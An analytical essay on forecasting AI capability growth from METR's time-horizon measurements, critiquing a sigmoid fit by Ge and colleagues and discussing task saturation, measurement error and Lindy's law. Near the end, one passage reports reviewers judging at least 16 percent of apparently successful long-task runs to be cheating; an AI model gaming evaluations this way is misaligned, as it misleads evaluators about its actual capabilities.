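In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged METR's exponential fit in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point was June 6, 2025, so by their fit growth had already begun to slow. The average squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential.

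The paper doesn't give a unit for those errors, but they are in squared minutes. Their square roots are about 5 and 18. If those were hours, even the smaller would exceed GPT-5's horizon, which was 2 hours 17 minutes according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

Measuring the errors in minutes favors the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimize those errors, while METR fitted its curve to minimize logarithmic errors. In squared minutes, a 10 percent miss on GPT-5 counts more than 1,000 times as much as one on GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. A fair comparison would also fit an exponential to the horizons in minutes, but Ge and colleagues don't report such a fit.

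The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues scored both curves on the data used to fit them. The extra parameter is the smaller problem, because with 15 data points the corrected Akaike criterion would favor the sigmoid if it reduced the squared error by more than about 22 percent, and it reduced it by 92 percent. But the criterion can't determine which curve is better here, because the two fits use different kinds of errors.

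The fitting method can greatly affect how well a curve appears to fit. Ge and colleagues tried a more flexible exponential curve that includes an ordinary exponential as a special case, so it should be able to fit at least as well. But its squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. They had fitted it to the AI models' success rates on individual tasks, not to the horizons in minutes, and they acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways isn't fair.

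The date of the inflection point is also suspicious, because it falls less than six months before the last observation in a series almost seven years long. This is what one would expect from the bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in fits to unfinished growth.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason why growth might level off. They divide a model's ability into what it can do without reasoning and what it gains from training to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024:

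h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

Base ability, b, and reasoning ability, r, are each a sigmoid of the model's release date. The constants γ1 and γ2 set their contributions, and r is zero for models without reasoning. The fit to METR's data puts the inflection point of base ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning ability in June 2026. According to this fit, reasoning kept overall growth going after base ability began to level off.

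The paper proves a theorem about a simpler version, the product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x - α)·σ(x - 2α)·...·σ(x - kα)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(-x)), x is time, and α is the gap between inflection points, which must be at least 2. Early on, every factor grows exponentially, so the product of k factors grows as e^(kx). Growth slows each time a factor levels off. With three factors, the product initially grows about 20-fold per unit of time, then 7-fold, then 2.7-fold. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

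The ceiling follows from the assumptions, since a product of a fixed number of bounded quantities is bounded. Like a chain of S-curves, the product can keep growing if new factors keep arriving. Ge and colleagues accept this, writing that progress would need another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning and that judging whether to expect one requires knowledge of the field.

The simplified product also can't reproduce the faster growth of the horizon in METR's data after reasoning models arrived in 2024, because its percentage growth rate can only fall. The fitted model avoids this problem because the 1 in its formula lets reasoning's contribution start near zero, then raise the growth rate, and finally level off.

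Some evidence suggests that reasoning gave each company a one-time boost. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that has continued since then, looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic found a similar acceleration, which many people attributed to AI systems helping with research. nostalgebraist asks whether it was the reasoning speed-up reaching Anthropic later. Either way, both companies' progress stayed at the faster rate afterward, whereas a sigmoid past its inflection point would have slowed.

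### How later models compare

METR measured time horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The single sigmoid must therefore have been roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is twice that, about three to three and a half hours.

The next table compares that ceiling with later measurements, and with a horizon that doubles every seven months starting from GPT-5.

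| Model | Measured horizon | Seven-month doubling | Ceiling of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 3 to 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 3 to 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 4.1 hours | 3 to 3.5 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, reported in November 2026 | About a work week | 10.5 hours | 3 to 3.5 hours |

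The figure for Opus 4.5 appeared in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from January 3. Opus 4.5 had therefore already passed the ceiling five weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but it wasn't among their 15 models. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information and gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

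METR changed its tasks during this period, so the measurements don't form a uniform series. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. Those margins are often a factor of two in each direction, and an error of that size would still leave Opus 4.6 at six hours or more.

The original exponential was also wrong. Its critics expected it to be too high, but it was too low, since a seven-month doubling gives only about a quarter of a work week.

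The two-part model did better than the single sigmoid, since Ge and colleagues' chart shows it staying close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have been about 7 hours at that point. Reasoning ability was by then at half its ceiling, so the model allows an eventual horizon of perhaps 14 hours. Recent measurements are also well above that.

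These comparisons refute the particular ceilings. Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. But they also argued that the data didn't support exponential growth even in the short term. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though its abstract repeats the more modest aim.

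### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate reanalysis, supports the point about fragility better than the sigmoid does. It fitted four curves to METR's task results for models up to GPT-5.2, using the same statistical method for each. The first was a straight line in ability, which is an exponential in the horizon because the ability scale corresponds to the horizon's logarithm. The others were a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

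All four fitted about equally well, even when scored on held-back data. Their forecasts disagree widely:

| Trend in ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The analysis also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the range assumed beforehand, so the data contained almost no information about it. Adding METR's older models changed little.

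Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise scored curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. This is evidence against a slowdown before the report came out in April 2026, but acceleration caused by a new method can still be the steep part of an S-curve.

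### A test running out of hard tasks

METR's tasks are becoming too easy to show what the best models can do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", and METR explained the consequences in a research note the next month. The set has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. When a model completes most of them, the curve is fitted to few failures on long tasks, so the horizon depends heavily on the method.

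Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in the standard analysis. When METR changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better. The standard curve has only one slope, and failures on very easy tasks make it shallower, which moves the 50 percent point to longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

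The human times are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about 29 percent of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measured time. Errors in individual times are likely to inflate the lengths of the longest tasks, and therefore the horizons of the best models. Using a rough method, METR found that correcting for this could lower those horizons by about 30 percent, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

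The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Saturation could change the slope by producing an error that grows with task length.

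Nguyen and Fithian found that equal ratios in the time humans need for a task don't represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024. If progress were measured by difficulty, the period since then would look faster relative to those years than it does on METR's chart, which is the opposite of a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the time horizons have grown exponentially.

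METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Companies can more easily train models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so progress on those tasks may not carry over to others.

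Cheating is another problem on long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. It also lists several 2026 models for which METR published no horizon, so the record has gaps where evidence of a slowdown would be most informative.

### Alexander's rule for unexplained trends

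In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone analyzes it. He compares Ge and colleagues' fit to the United Nations' repeated forecasts that falling birth rates were about to stabilize, and to yearly forecasts that solar power's growth was about to stop.

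He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what causes it. For a trend nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI to 2019, so by this rule it would last another seven years, and he puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22 percent.

These figures follow from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted s years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

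s/(s + t)

If s is 7 and t is 2, the chance of continuing is 7/9, so the chance of ending sooner is about 22 percent. The chance of lasting another seven years is one half, so seven years is the median remaining time. Alexander also calls it the average, but the average of this distribution is infinite.

Several hardware trends that eventually slowed allow a rough test of the rule. The table shows how long each had lasted by 1990 and by 2000, and how much longer it continued. Some starting dates are simply where the data begin.

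| Trend | Age in 1990 | Years left in 1990 | Age in 2000 | Years left in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 19 | 14 | 29 | 4 |
| Single-thread speed | 4 | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Disk density | 19 | About 20 | 29 | About 10 |
| Disk price | About 9 | About 21 | About 19 | About 11 |
| DRAM capacity per chip | About 12 | 8 | Ended in 1998 | |

The rule gave a reasonable median in 1990, when its predictions were too short for three trends and too long for two. In 2000 they were too long for all four remaining trends. The table is biased against the rule because it leaves out trends that haven't slowed, but the pattern also reflects a weakness in the rule. It underestimates how long any finite trend will continue during the first half of the trend's life and overestimates it during the second. It is therefore right on average over the trend's whole life, but doesn't help predict when the end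 is near. Related trends can also end at about the same time, so applying the rule to several of them doesn't provide independent evidence.

Alexander's rule dates a trend from its last change in shape. METR's time horizons for AI doubled about every seven months until 2024 and have doubled about every four months since, so the current trend is about two years old. Counting from 2024, the rule gives a 50 percent chance that the trend will change within another two years, compared with 22 percent when counting from an earlier date. That change could be another acceleration.

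Forecasters who model the cause of the growth haven't been more accurate so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, argued that growth was fast because companies were rapidly increasing the share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning. That share can't exceed 100 percent, so the forecast predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than a curve fitted to the horizons, because it identifies what limits the growth. By November 2026 the reported doubling time was still 3.6 months, but the predicted slowdown could come in 2027.
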